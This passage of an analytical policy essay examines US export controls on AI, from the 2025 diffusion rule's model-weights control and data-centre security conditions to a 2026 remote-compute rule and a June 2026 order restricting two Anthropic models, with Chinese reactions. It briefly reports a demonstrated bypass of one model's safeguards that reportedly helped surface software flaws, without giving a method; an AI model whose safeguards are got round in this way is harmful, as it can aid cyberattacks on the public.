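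Biden's appointees gave the warning and Trump's dropped the control, so what Trump's appointees did is poor evidence of what Biden's believed. The argument works better against the Trump administration, which had eighteen months to write a narrower rule on weights. When it finally went through the old rule provision by provision, it deleted the control on weights while keeping parts of the chip regime. The administration evidently did not consider protecting weights by general regulation a priority.

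But if dropping the control on model weights shows that safety was never the purpose, it shows the same about keeping frontier AI for the United States. An administration that wanted a monopoly could have scrapped the chip quotas, which cost American companies sales, and kept the weights control, which cost them almost nothing. Monopoly therefore cannot have been much of a priority either, at least not by this means.

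The critic can correctly answer that a monopoly needs no regulation as long as American developers keep their best weights private. But an official worried about terrorists could also say that no regulation was needed, because those developers were already guarding the weights closely.

BIS most likely dropped the weights control in May 2025 along with the chip quotas because nobody influential had a reason to keep it. Companies were angry about the chip controls and foreign governments about their place in the ranking, and BIS responded to both by abandoning the whole rule. That doesn't explain the November 2026 decision, in which BIS again cited weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, this time as reasons to limit access to computing power. The Trump administration had therefore kept the security argument but stopped using it to justify a general control on weights.

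## How were the security requirements for data centres read, and what happened when they returned in 2026?

The diffusion rule would have let BIS inspect approved data centres abroad and obtain customer lists from operators in most countries. The most detailed Chinese objection to such powers seems to date from March 2026 and concerns a different American plan. Yao Xu and Li Chenyao, of Fudan University's centre for global AI governance, argued that inspections and disclosure would turn foreign data centres into American "enclaves", though they called Biden's rule "largely defensive". In November 2026 BIS brought back customer checks in a new form to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad.

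### What an approved data centre had to accept

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened validated status, its advance approval to receive controlled chips, to data centres in October 2024, and the diffusion rule added a long list of conditions. BIS wanted these conditions to prevent theft, especially of model weights, and diversion, in which someone the controls exclude gets the chips or the use of them. In the table, "embargoed countries" are those under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. China was the one that mattered for most operators.

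| Area | What the operator had to do | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Follow US Defense Department building standards, have no windows where the servers stand, and keep a guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response | Burglary and tampering |
| Computer security | Meet the top tier of the US government's standard for cloud services, with a yearly check by an accredited assessor | Hacking |
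| Model weights | Keep them on devices that no other organisation uses, and limit how fast data can leave | Copying of the file |
| Staff | Vet everyone with unescorted access | Insiders who steal or let others in |
| Ownership and partners | Have no ties to the armed forces or intelligence services of embargoed countries; report shareholders and joint ventures from there | Pressure on the company from a foreign government |
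| Supply chain | Stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from embargoed countries | Hidden access through the equipment |
| Transport and disposal | Follow a shipping plan, report losses within 30 days, and dispose of old chips verifiably | Chips that disappear on the way in or out |
| Reporting | Account for all chips twice a year, keep records for five years, and cooperate with BIS audits of records and facilities | Diversion that nobody notices |

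To limit outgoing data, the operator had to work out how fast each connection to the weights needed to send it and cap the connection at that speed. If someone could still copy the whole file within six months at that speed, BIS allowed access only through a narrow and closely checked API. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so any connection faster than roughly 127 kilobytes a second, which is many times slower than most home internet connections, would have required such an API.

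BIS required data-centre operators to screen staff by their past employers, not their nationality. Operators had to turn away anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, army or intelligence services, but could admit former employees of Chinese companies after extra checks on any remaining ties.

The conditions on buildings, computer security, model weights and staff are roughly the precautions a careful owner of a very valuable file would take anyway, and they would hinder a terrorist as much as a rival's spy.

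Other conditions went well beyond guarding chips and files. The operator, its parent company and its subsidiaries had to follow American limits on investing in Chinese technology as if they were American. They also had to make sure nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data. A Brazilian operator could have protected its servers perfectly and still lost its approval because its parent company had invested in a Chinese chipmaker. The investment condition has more to do with making foreign companies follow American policy than with preventing theft, although BIS could argue that such an investor is more open to pressure from Beijing.

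### Two kinds of approval

BIS offered two kinds of approval. Companies headquartered in the United States or a listed ally could apply for one of them, universal validated end user status. A single authorisation then let them build data centres around the world, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a law-firm summary. They could not build in the embargoed countries or Macau. A universal operator had to tell BIS 180 days before it received chips at a new site and 60 days before it moved chips between countries.

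Companies from the middle group of countries could become national validated end users. They needed a separate approval for each country, and BIS limited how much computing power they could install there. They also had to meet several demands that universal operators did not:

- They had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers when they applied, unless the law prohibited it, and an updated list of current customers twice a year.
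- They had to show that they could verify that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to reach a secure server nearby and return. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away.
- Their government had to have an arrangement with Washington. If either side ended it, BIS could withdraw the operator's approval.

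The customer lists had a plausible purpose. BIS had reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, and officials could check the lists for more such buyers. But a Chinese front company could deceive a Japanese operator as easily as an Indian one, and BIS required only the Indian operator to list its customers. BIS may have relied on the Japanese government to catch such cases. Even so, an Indian operator had to reveal commercial secrets to a foreign government when its Japanese competitor in the same city did not.

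Because of the withdrawal in May 2025, no operator ever had to meet this version of the conditions.

### The draft of March 2026

Conditions on remote use returned in January 2026, this time on sales to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. Buyers had to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Yao and Li doubted that this relaxation was generous. They thought controlled sales could keep foreign competitors in a "long-term follower position" with fewer drawbacks than a complete ban, which would push them to develop their own chips.

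BIS was also working on a new worldwide rule, which Bloomberg revealed on 5 March. According to Fudan University's analysis, the requirements would have depended on how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, a buyer wanted. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 would have had a limited exemption. Buyers of more than 1,000 would probably have needed the US government's approval before applying for a licence. If more than 200,000 were going to a single company, the host government would have had to give strict security assurances, and the buyer would have had to make a "matching investment" in American AI.

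This draft was harder on allies than the diffusion rule because it sorted buyers by size instead of by country. British companies could have bought chips under the diffusion rule after signing a certificate. Yao and Li give the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. They say the draft would have brought all of Nscale's sites in Europe under American scrutiny.

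A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect what President Trump had said about export controls, and another official called it "a very, very early set of ideas". On 13 March a government website showed that the draft had been withdrawn. Three days later the Commerce Department invited American companies to form consortia and propose complete AI packages for export, including chips, data storage, models and cybersecurity measures. Yao and Li see this as another form of supervision, in which Washington would choose the suppliers and influence foreign computing through them instead of checking every project.

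### An American "enclave"?

Yao and Li argue that the draft would have weakened host countries' sovereignty, starting with the disclosures it required. To win approval, an operator would have had to tell American officials what the data centre was for, how it made money, who rented its computing power and even how the models running there were designed. The Commerce Department might also have claimed the right to inspect the servers and their logs on site. An operator would probably have got no chips if it refused, but might have lost its customers' trust if it agreed. They say the data centre, though on the host country's soil, would increasingly have been managed like an American "enclave".

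Much of this is a forecast. Yao and Li worked from leaked reports of a draft and filled the gaps with existing BIS practice and bills before Congress, such as one that would require chips to report their location. They usually qualify these inferences with "may" or "could", but state their conclusions more firmly.

Yao and Li also call the Biden rule "largely defensive" and describe the plans of Trump's second term as more aggressive and transactional. Yet the diffusion rule already provided for audits of foreign facilities, required customer lists from national operators and restricted their parent companies' investments. If inspection and disclosure make an enclave, Biden's officials had designed one fourteen months before the draft. The matching investment was the new part of the draft, since the diffusion rule did not require anyone to put money into the American economy in return for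 chips. Yao and Li are therefore right that the later plan was more transactional.

"Enclave" is too strong a word for either plan. Under the diffusion rule, BIS could not enter a data centre in Mumbai by force. Its main sanction was to withdraw the operator's approval and refuse more chips, though it reserved other penalties under American law. The Indian government had to agree to an arrangement first and could end it. An Indian law against revealing customers' names would have excused the operator from listing them. Countries also accept foreign inspectors in fields such as nuclear energy without losing authority over the sites.

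The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required approved operators to have procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", a condition that supports the enclave argument better than anything Yao and Li cite. The host government is the party most able to seize chips openly, rather than steal them. BIS did not say how an operator should resist that government, and it may have been thinking only of confiscation by a hostile regime. Still, a foreign government could fairly object to a condition that seems to require a company on its territory to resist its authorities.

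### What the Gulf states gained and accepted

Yao and Li draw their main evidence of how such bargains work from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025, according to Fudan University, the Commerce Department approved exports equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to two companies in these countries. The UAE accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years.

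The investment can hardly be the price of those chips, which would cost a few billion dollars. The UAE presumably expected a return on its money and a much wider relationship with Washington. The deal also fits the draft less closely than Yao and Li suggest, because it involved fewer than a fifth of the 200,000 chips at which the draft would have required matching investment.

Removing Huawei's equipment is a clearer loss of independence. The UAE gave up the option of a Chinese supplier in exchange for chips that it could not get anywhere else. Those chips went into data centres in the Gulf, where they add to the region's own computing power. The UAE agreed voluntarily, which shows that it thought the bargain worthwhile, but a worthwhile bargain can still have poor terms when the seller has no real competitor.

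Rich countries can also afford terms that poorer ones can't. The diffusion rule's conditions were intrusive, but an Indonesian company could in principle have met them without investing in the United States. Under the draft, a very large project in Indonesia would have required both American approval and investment in the United States. Yao and Li's worry that poorer countries would fall behind is therefore more persuasive against the draft than against the diffusion rule.

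American critics raised a similar objection. Saif Khan, a national security official under Biden, thought the draft could help stop the technology from spreading, but feared the administration would use such broad licence requirements as leverage over allies "rather than for security".

These criticisms are milder than the accusation of monopoly. Yao and Li describe the United States as a "gatekeeper" that designs the chips, sets the rules and collects the profits. That role depends on letting others in and making them pay, whereas a monopolist of frontier AI would want to keep them out. Yao and Li also call the Biden framework largely defensive, and so come close to accepting that its security purpose was real.

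### Renting instead of buying

Yao and Li pointed out in March that even a perfectly guarded chip can serve an excluded customer if the data centre rents out its computing power over the internet. They described press reports that a company called Megaspeed had bought Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in Malaysia, installed them in local data centres and rented the computing power to foreign customers. Tracking the chips' location would not have helped, because they stayed in the data centres.

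In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to American technology. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

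Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked and work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

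With 760 H100s at 40 percent utilisation, a Chinese company could repeat a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about four months, but it would need more than ten years to reach the diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. The limit allows modest training but not training at the frontier, which matches the stated aim. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's statement that the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips.

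But the control seems to go further than this aim requires. The diffusion rule expressly let approved operators rent out computing power to customers, including Chinese companies, for running finished models, and restricted only the training of very large ones. The new threshold appears to count computing power whatever the customer does with it, except for commercial recommenders, presumably the systems that choose which videos or products to show people. A Chinese company that wants to run a chatbot for customers in Southeast Asia could reach the limit without training anything.

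The rule also reaches far outside the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, if a Malaysian company that has owned its chips for years decides to rent a large share of them to a Chinese customer, that change of use can itself require a licence, even though the chips stay where they are and neither company is American. Foreign-made equipment is normally exempt from American export rules if it contains only a little controlled American content, but BIS has removed that exemption here for anyone who knows of a prohibited use. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of such earlier arrangements contestable.

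The Malaysian example supports Yao and Li's argument better than the draft they were writing about does. Washington would not need to inspect a data centre to decide whom it may serve. Yao and Li expected VPNs to defeat such controls, but VPNs are less of a problem here because they hide a user's location, and the new rule depends on who owns the customer. Data centres have to investigate ownership before they sign a contract, though a well-disguised front company would be harder to catch.

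### Five more countries

BIS also began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries. All five had been in the diffusion rule's middle group, so their companies became subject to a new licence requirement eighteen months after an earlier one was lifted in May 2025.

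The requirement exempts buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. The diffusion rule had given similar advantages to companies from eighteen allied destinations as well. Going by Morrison Foerster's description, a Japanese or French company in Malaysia now has to apply for a licence too.

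BIS can supervise American companies more easily than foreign ones, which is a real security reason for the exclusion. But the exclusion also favours American companies over those from allied countries that BIS had trusted in January 2025. On this point, the November rule supports the Chinese suspicion of commercial motives better than the diffusion rule did. However, the advantage it gives is in running data centres, which falls short of exclusive possession of the best models.

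### The Foreign Ministry's reply

Guo Jiakun, the spokesperson who had answered for the Foreign Ministry in January 2025, responded on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), he called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", repeated the ministry's usual accusations and promised "necessary steps". He also made a new complaint, that the restrictions contradicted understandings the two governments had reached, though Xinhua does not say which.

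The old phrases fit the November rule better than the diffusion rule. The Commerce Ministry's complaint about obstructed trade with third parties described the diffusion rule only loosely, but the November rule applies directly to a contract between a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese customer. "Coercion" also fairly describes telling the data centre to get a licence for that customer or risk losing future chips.

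In Xinhua's account, Guo did not respond to the American claim that restricted chips were reaching China through the five countries, or discuss those countries' sovereignty, which had been central to Yao and Li's argument. In January 2025 he had accused Washington of denying progress to developing countries, but this time he defended the interests of Chinese companies and global supply chains.

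## What changed when Washington restricted two AI models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, five months before the rule on remote computing, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two AI models unless their maker, Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, obtained a licence. BIS had expressly avoided stopping foreigners from using American models in the diffusion rule. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the department lifted the order 18 days later. A commentator in the Chinese financial newspaper National Business Daily saw the order as an attempt to monopolise the best AI. Other Chinese writers took the danger of misuse seriously, or were more suspicious of Anthropic than of the American government.

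### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two have similar technical foundations, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that restrict what it will discuss about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. The company had warned that Fable 5 could do serious damage without its safeguards.

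On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that a particular item needs a licence, without issuing a general rule. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times (2026), commerce secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it cut off all of them.

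In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. He did not mention cybersecurity or explain how those services might use the models. The reason that emerged publicly was a possible jailbreak, meaning a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards.

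Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes both sides of the dispute. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks called the vulnerability serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

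Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It added that no developer can yet make safeguards that withstand every bypass attempt, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government gave it no written evidence. The law firm Steptoe describes the bypass as slightly more serious than Anthropic did, because in one case the model also showed how to exploit a flaw. That still does not show that a foreign intelligence service would have gained something it could not get elsewhere.

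Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's own could also use the model, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

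The Commerce Department lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In return, according to Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to look for security flaws in its own models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. The department's own AI laboratory had tested a new safeguard. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed (Cybersecurity News, 2026).

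### Use instead of possession

The June order differed from the diffusion rule in almost every respect.

| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Order to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What BIS controlled | Weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more | Two named models, including their use over the internet |
| Who was shut out | Mainly companies from outside the United States and eighteen listed allies | All foreign nationals and foreign companies |
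| Foreign staff of American developers | Permanent employees exempt | Shut out until 26 June |
| Form | Published regulation with reasons | Letter to one company |
| Time to comply | Four months for most provisions | Under ninety minutes |
| In practice | Never enforced | Obeyed the same evening, lifted after 18 days |

The most important change was that the restrictions extended from model weights to access. In 2025, BIS kept most foreigners from obtaining the weights but still let them use the models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department blocked that use too. A bank in São Paulo that relied on API access, for example, would have suddenly lost it.

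The two measures also dealt with different dangers. A control on weights protects against someone copying the file, but not against a customer who tricks the model into giving help it should refuse, because that customer never touches the weights. If the bypass was as serious as Sacks said, the diffusion rule would have been no use against it, and restricting access was at least aimed at the right problem. Treating the June order as a tougher version of the 2025 control is therefore somewhat misleading.

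The order also differed in treating allies and rivals alike. It applied to every foreign national, meaning anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A Chinese citizen with permanent residence in California could in principle have kept using Fable 5, while a British cabinet minister could not. Lutnick based this worldwide ban partly on a military intelligence regulation that applies to particular countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public reports of the models' abilities gave BIS some grounds for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls the extension to every foreigner unprecedented.

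### Was it an export at all?

American export law covers technology that a foreigner receives, but it is unclear whether someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives the model. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked it.

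Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might defend itself. The department's best argument is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough use can transfer a model's abilities, then use begins to resemble an export. But BIS already lets companies show foreigners in the United States the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that doesn't make the program a controlled export, the possibility of distillation should not make every chat with Fable 5 one either.

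The essay also suggests that the department could not have used the control list instead, because BIS had rescinded the diffusion rule in May 2025. But BIS had not yet formally repealed the rule, so ECCN 4E091 was still on the list. That entry would have applied to Anthropic's weights but not to its customers.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Members of Congress had already asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice as required, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). A suspicious reader in Beijing would find the procedure worse than in 2025, when BIS published its reasons. This time the public learned the terms because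 Bloomberg obtained the letter containing them and published it on 16 June.

### The "enclosure movement"

National Business Daily commentator Du Hengfeng accused the United States of seeking a monopoly more directly than Chinese writers had when criticizing the weights control. In a 15 June article, Du called the order an "enclosure movement" (圈地运动) for AI, comparing the United States to the landlords who once fenced off common land and grew rich on it. Du wrote that Washington was using regulation as a cover to lock the best AI inside its borders, which would leave other countries to make do with second-rate models and fall further behind.

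Du's article mentions other explanations, such as Amazon's report of a bypass and Anthropic's long quarrel with the administration, which had led the Pentagon to list the company as a security risk. But Du gave more weight to the Pentagon and other American agencies keeping full use of the models. Du argued that if a model is safe enough for the Pentagon, the order can't really have been about repairing a fault.

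Du's claim that agencies kept full use is doubtful and has no source. Anthropic said it was cutting off all users, and government agencies were among the institutions that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, so at least some of them had lost it. The Pentagon had also thrown Anthropic out before the order, as the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, boasted afterwards. A weaker version of Du's point is correct, because the order's text restricted only foreigners, and American agencies would have been free to use the models if Anthropic had been able to serve them separately.

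Du's argument about cyber power is better. Mythos had found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that expert reviewers had missed for 27 years. Such a tool can protect a country's banks and power grid or help to attack another's, so a country that has it alone can act first in both defense and attack. Lutnick had roughly the same fear about Chinese and Russian intelligence, so he shares Du's view of what the models can do but disagrees about who should be trusted with them.

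The comparison with enclosure fits less well. Commoners had used the land for generations before landlords fenced it off, but Fable 5 had always belonged to Anthropic and had been on sale for three days. The government also shut out Anthropic's domestic customers and cost the company money, while landlords who enclosed land usually kept access to it themselves.

### Uranium and thresholds

An essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, published the same day under the name Yuantai, compared frontier models to enriched uranium. Uranium ore is common and mostly unguarded, but uranium enriched past a certain level is one of the most closely watched materials on earth. Yuantai argues that the skills in a model are likewise harmless while they are scattered among engineers, code libraries and scientific papers. Governments are alarmed because a model concentrates those skills, so that one person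 can call on all of them with a single request.

Yuantai expected that within ten years, governments would have outside reviewers check every frontier model before release. The reviewers would measure its size, depth of reasoning and range, much as inspectors measure the share of uranium-235, and export controls would apply automatically above a set level.

Yuantai describes the June order as the first time anyone had brought an AI model under export control, though BIS had already tried a similar control with the diffusion rule's compute threshold. The comparison with uranium fails for such thresholds, because physics determines how far uranium must be enriched for a bomb, but nobody has found a number that separates dangerous models from safe ones.

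The comparison does not settle the question of motive either, though Yuantai's history is useful. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear technology under government control and cut scientists off from colleagues abroad. The danger was real, and the United States was also the only country with the bomb and wanted to stay that way. Controls on AI could likewise both guard against danger and preserve an American advantage.

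The forecast has been half right so far. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI also limited the release of its newest model, GPT-5.6 (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government (Mayer Brown). Together with Anthropic's promise to coordinate its launches, this looks like the start of government review before release. No technical thresholds have followed. Mayer Brown thought BIS might publish a control with technical limits once it knew which models worried it, but in November BIS deleted its only threshold for models.

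Yao Xu, who had described foreign data centres as American enclaves, thought thresholds were dangerous for a different reason. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao and Guo Borui discuss an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published the day before the order. Amodei wanted outside experts to test every model above a compute threshold and the government to have power to block dangerous ones. Yao and Guo point out that Anthropic already pays for such tests, so a legal requirement would cost it little. The requirement would burden start-ups, universities and developers of open models, and so protect Anthropic from competition.

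In this version of the charge, the company is the one seeking a monopoly. How persuasive the charge is depends on the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 operations would affect well-funded rivals, including those that publish their weights. It would not affect universities or most start-ups, which could not afford enough chips to reach it. Without claiming that Amodei's warnings are insincere, Yao and Guo write that safety claims and commercial interests can reinforce each other. That seems right, and someone could say the same of the government.

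Yao and Guo also note that Anthropic's closeness to American strategy did not protect it. Amodei called for tighter chip controls and a coalition of democracies, and a day later the Commerce Department shut off the company's best product worldwide. They conclude that a company that ties itself to state power may become its target. This does not fit well with the view that government and industry are working together to keep AI for themselves.

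### How seriously Chinese researchers took the danger

The fullest Chinese discussion of the safety question appeared in the science journal Science and Technology Review, in an article that Huxiu republished on 2 August. Zhang Xi, a professor of cybersecurity at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the journal that a model whose safeguards had been bypassed might make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks easier to carry out, which could seriously threaten national security. Zhang mentioned a serving American soldier who had consulted ChatGPT about explosives before a blast outside a Trump hotel.

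Zhang also thought that if a model could not resist such attempts in high-risk areas, a government might have grounds to restrict access. Zhang said developers focus on stopping bypasses that work broadly, while narrow ones remain very hard to prevent. This supports both Washington's view that bypasses matter and Anthropic's view that nobody can rule out the narrow kind.

Two researchers at Fudan University were more doubtful about the restriction. Zhang Xiaohan accepted that it would slow the spread of attack methods and keep automated tools from unskilled people. But Zhang said determined attackers could turn to underground tools and to open models run on their own machines, while honest researchers and small security teams lost access to the best models, so the restriction might weaken defence more than attack. Zhang also said that American rules mix security judgements with geopolitical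 aims, and that real dangers should be kept separate from commercial competition and technological blockade.

Dai Jiarun was more concerned with how to measure the danger. A model becomes much more dangerous when it can run programs, search the internet and control other systems, so Dai wanted regulators to grade the models and then assess the whole system around them. By that standard, counting training operations and naming two products were both crude methods.

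None of these researchers treats the safety concerns as an American invention. Zhang Xiaohan's view that real dangers and geopolitical aims are mixed is close to the most plausible reading of the diffusion rule, and it comes from people who work on the technical problem. They spoke to a scientific journal weeks after the order ended, so they probably found it easier to be calm than Du did on the first working day.

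*从Anthropic解禁，看懂美国AI管制的两难处境* (2026), which Huxiu (虎嗅) took from a Chinese account on the digital economy, saw the episode as a policy dilemma. Drawing on William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the US Commerce Department, it argues that controls that are too loose let rivals obtain the technology, while controls that are too tight deprive American companies of the foreign sales that pay for research and lead foreign buyers to look for alternatives. The article doubts that better safeguards would solve this. Safeguards may stop users from bypassing restrictions, but they can't stop someone from buying access legitimately and reselling it, or from using a model's answers to train a rival. On this reading, Washington imposed the order and dropped it within weeks because it had no good option, rather than as part of a plan for monopoly.

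### No word from the ministries, or about 2025

Neither of the ministries that had condemned the diffusion rule seems to have commented on the order. The Foreign Ministry held daily press conferences from 15 to 18 June, beginning with *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on June 15, 2026* (2026), and none of the four transcripts contains a question or answer about the order. On 17 June, AFP asked about reports that Washington had held off blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese companies to avoid raising tensions. Lin, the spokesperson, repeated the usual complaint that Washington overstretches national security and abuses export controls.

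Lin was answering questions, so the silence partly reflects what reporters chose to ask. But the Commerce Ministry can issue statements whenever it likes, and it had done so at the start of June, when Washington closed a loophole in chip exports to Chinese companies abroad, as Caixin's *Business Brief (June 5)* (2026) reported. The Foreign Ministry could also have repeated Mao Ning's remark at its 5 June press conference that AI "should not be owned by major countries". Washington's restrictions a week later illustrated that complaint better than anything in the diffusion rule, but no spokesperson is known to have cited them. Even Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) kept to the facts.

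The ministries may have seen no need to involve themselves in a dispute between the American government and an American company. China had also lost less than others. Anthropic had announced its own limits on Fable 5 before the order, and these already seemed to be aimed at Chinese AI laboratories, according to Shen (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*. Both ministries usually protested about chip controls, which hurt large Chinese companies directly.

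The five Chinese commentaries (Du's article, the essay on uranium, the Fudan analysis, Science and Technology Review and the piece on Washington's dilemma) do not mention the diffusion rule either. Science and Technology Review describes earlier American controls as covering chips, equipment and cloud computing, and omits the control on model weights. The American lawyer Rozenshtein does cite the rule as the nearest precedent, but he wrongly writes that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office. BIS did not act until May 2025.

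Du could have argued that two administrations from different parties had both tried to keep foreigners away from the best models, but did not. The omission suggests that the weights control had made little impression in China, although a think tank under the industry ministry had translated it for officials. The monopoly charge of June 2026 seems to have been a new reaction to that month's restrictions, and is poor evidence of how anyone in China had understood the January 2025 rule.

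### Was this a monopoly?

The order supports the charge better than the diffusion rule did on one point, because Lutnick shut out every foreigner, while the rule had spared allied companies. A foreigner who gets past a model's safeguards is no more dangerous than an American who does the same, so a ban based on nationality looks strange as a safety measure. The department first relaxed the order for American institutions.

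Much of this follows from the law the Commerce Department was using. Export controls apply to foreigners, and they gave the department no general power to withdraw a product from the American market. If Sacks's account is right, the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or take it down for everyone, including Americans. A government that wanted to keep the model for its own citizens would not have asked for that. The advantage for American institutions also lasted only four days before Fable 5 returned to users around the world.

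The choice of target casts doubt on both monopoly and safety as explanations. Anthropic's other models stayed available to foreigners throughout, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. A government trying to keep frontier AI at home would have restricted all of these models, and one worried only about safety would also have looked at other models with the same abilities. Steptoe reports that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or "extreme national-security hawkery". The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that a private quarrel with Anthropic was not the whole explanation, though it may have played a part.

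The order is much better evidence of dependence, because it showed customers abroad that Washington can cut off an American model in an evening, by a letter they have no right to read. Yuantai describes a company that spends three months adapting its tools to Fable 5, training its staff and writing hundreds of scripts around the model's answers. The company comes to rely on the model much as it would on a machine in its factory, but in law the model is a service that the supplier can stop. Yuantai thinks the customer could recover at most the last month's subscription. *The Cutoff* (chinaaidispatch, 2026) reports that the order confirmed to Chinese developers that their access to American models is a revocable licence.

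The diffusion rule and the June order would have been more troubling together than either was alone. The rule would have kept most foreign companies from holding copies of the best models, making them rely on access that the order showed could disappear. A company with its own copy of the weights could have carried on. But BIS was not enforcing the weights control in June 2026, and foreign customers had nothing to fall back on mainly because American developers had chosen to keep their weights private. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, saw an opening for models that customers can download and keep, particularly cheaper ones from China.

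## What has China done about its own model weights, and does that weaken the charge?

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and some Chinese legal scholars see this as a way around American controls. But in October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on some large models, citing cyberattacks and the risk of malicious groups getting the technology. BIS had given similar reasons in January 2025. Beijing's proposal makes it harder to argue that a government restricting model weights for security must be hiding another motive, though it doesn't address the Chinese complaints about chip quotas and American jurisdiction abroad.

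### Publishing weights to escape export law

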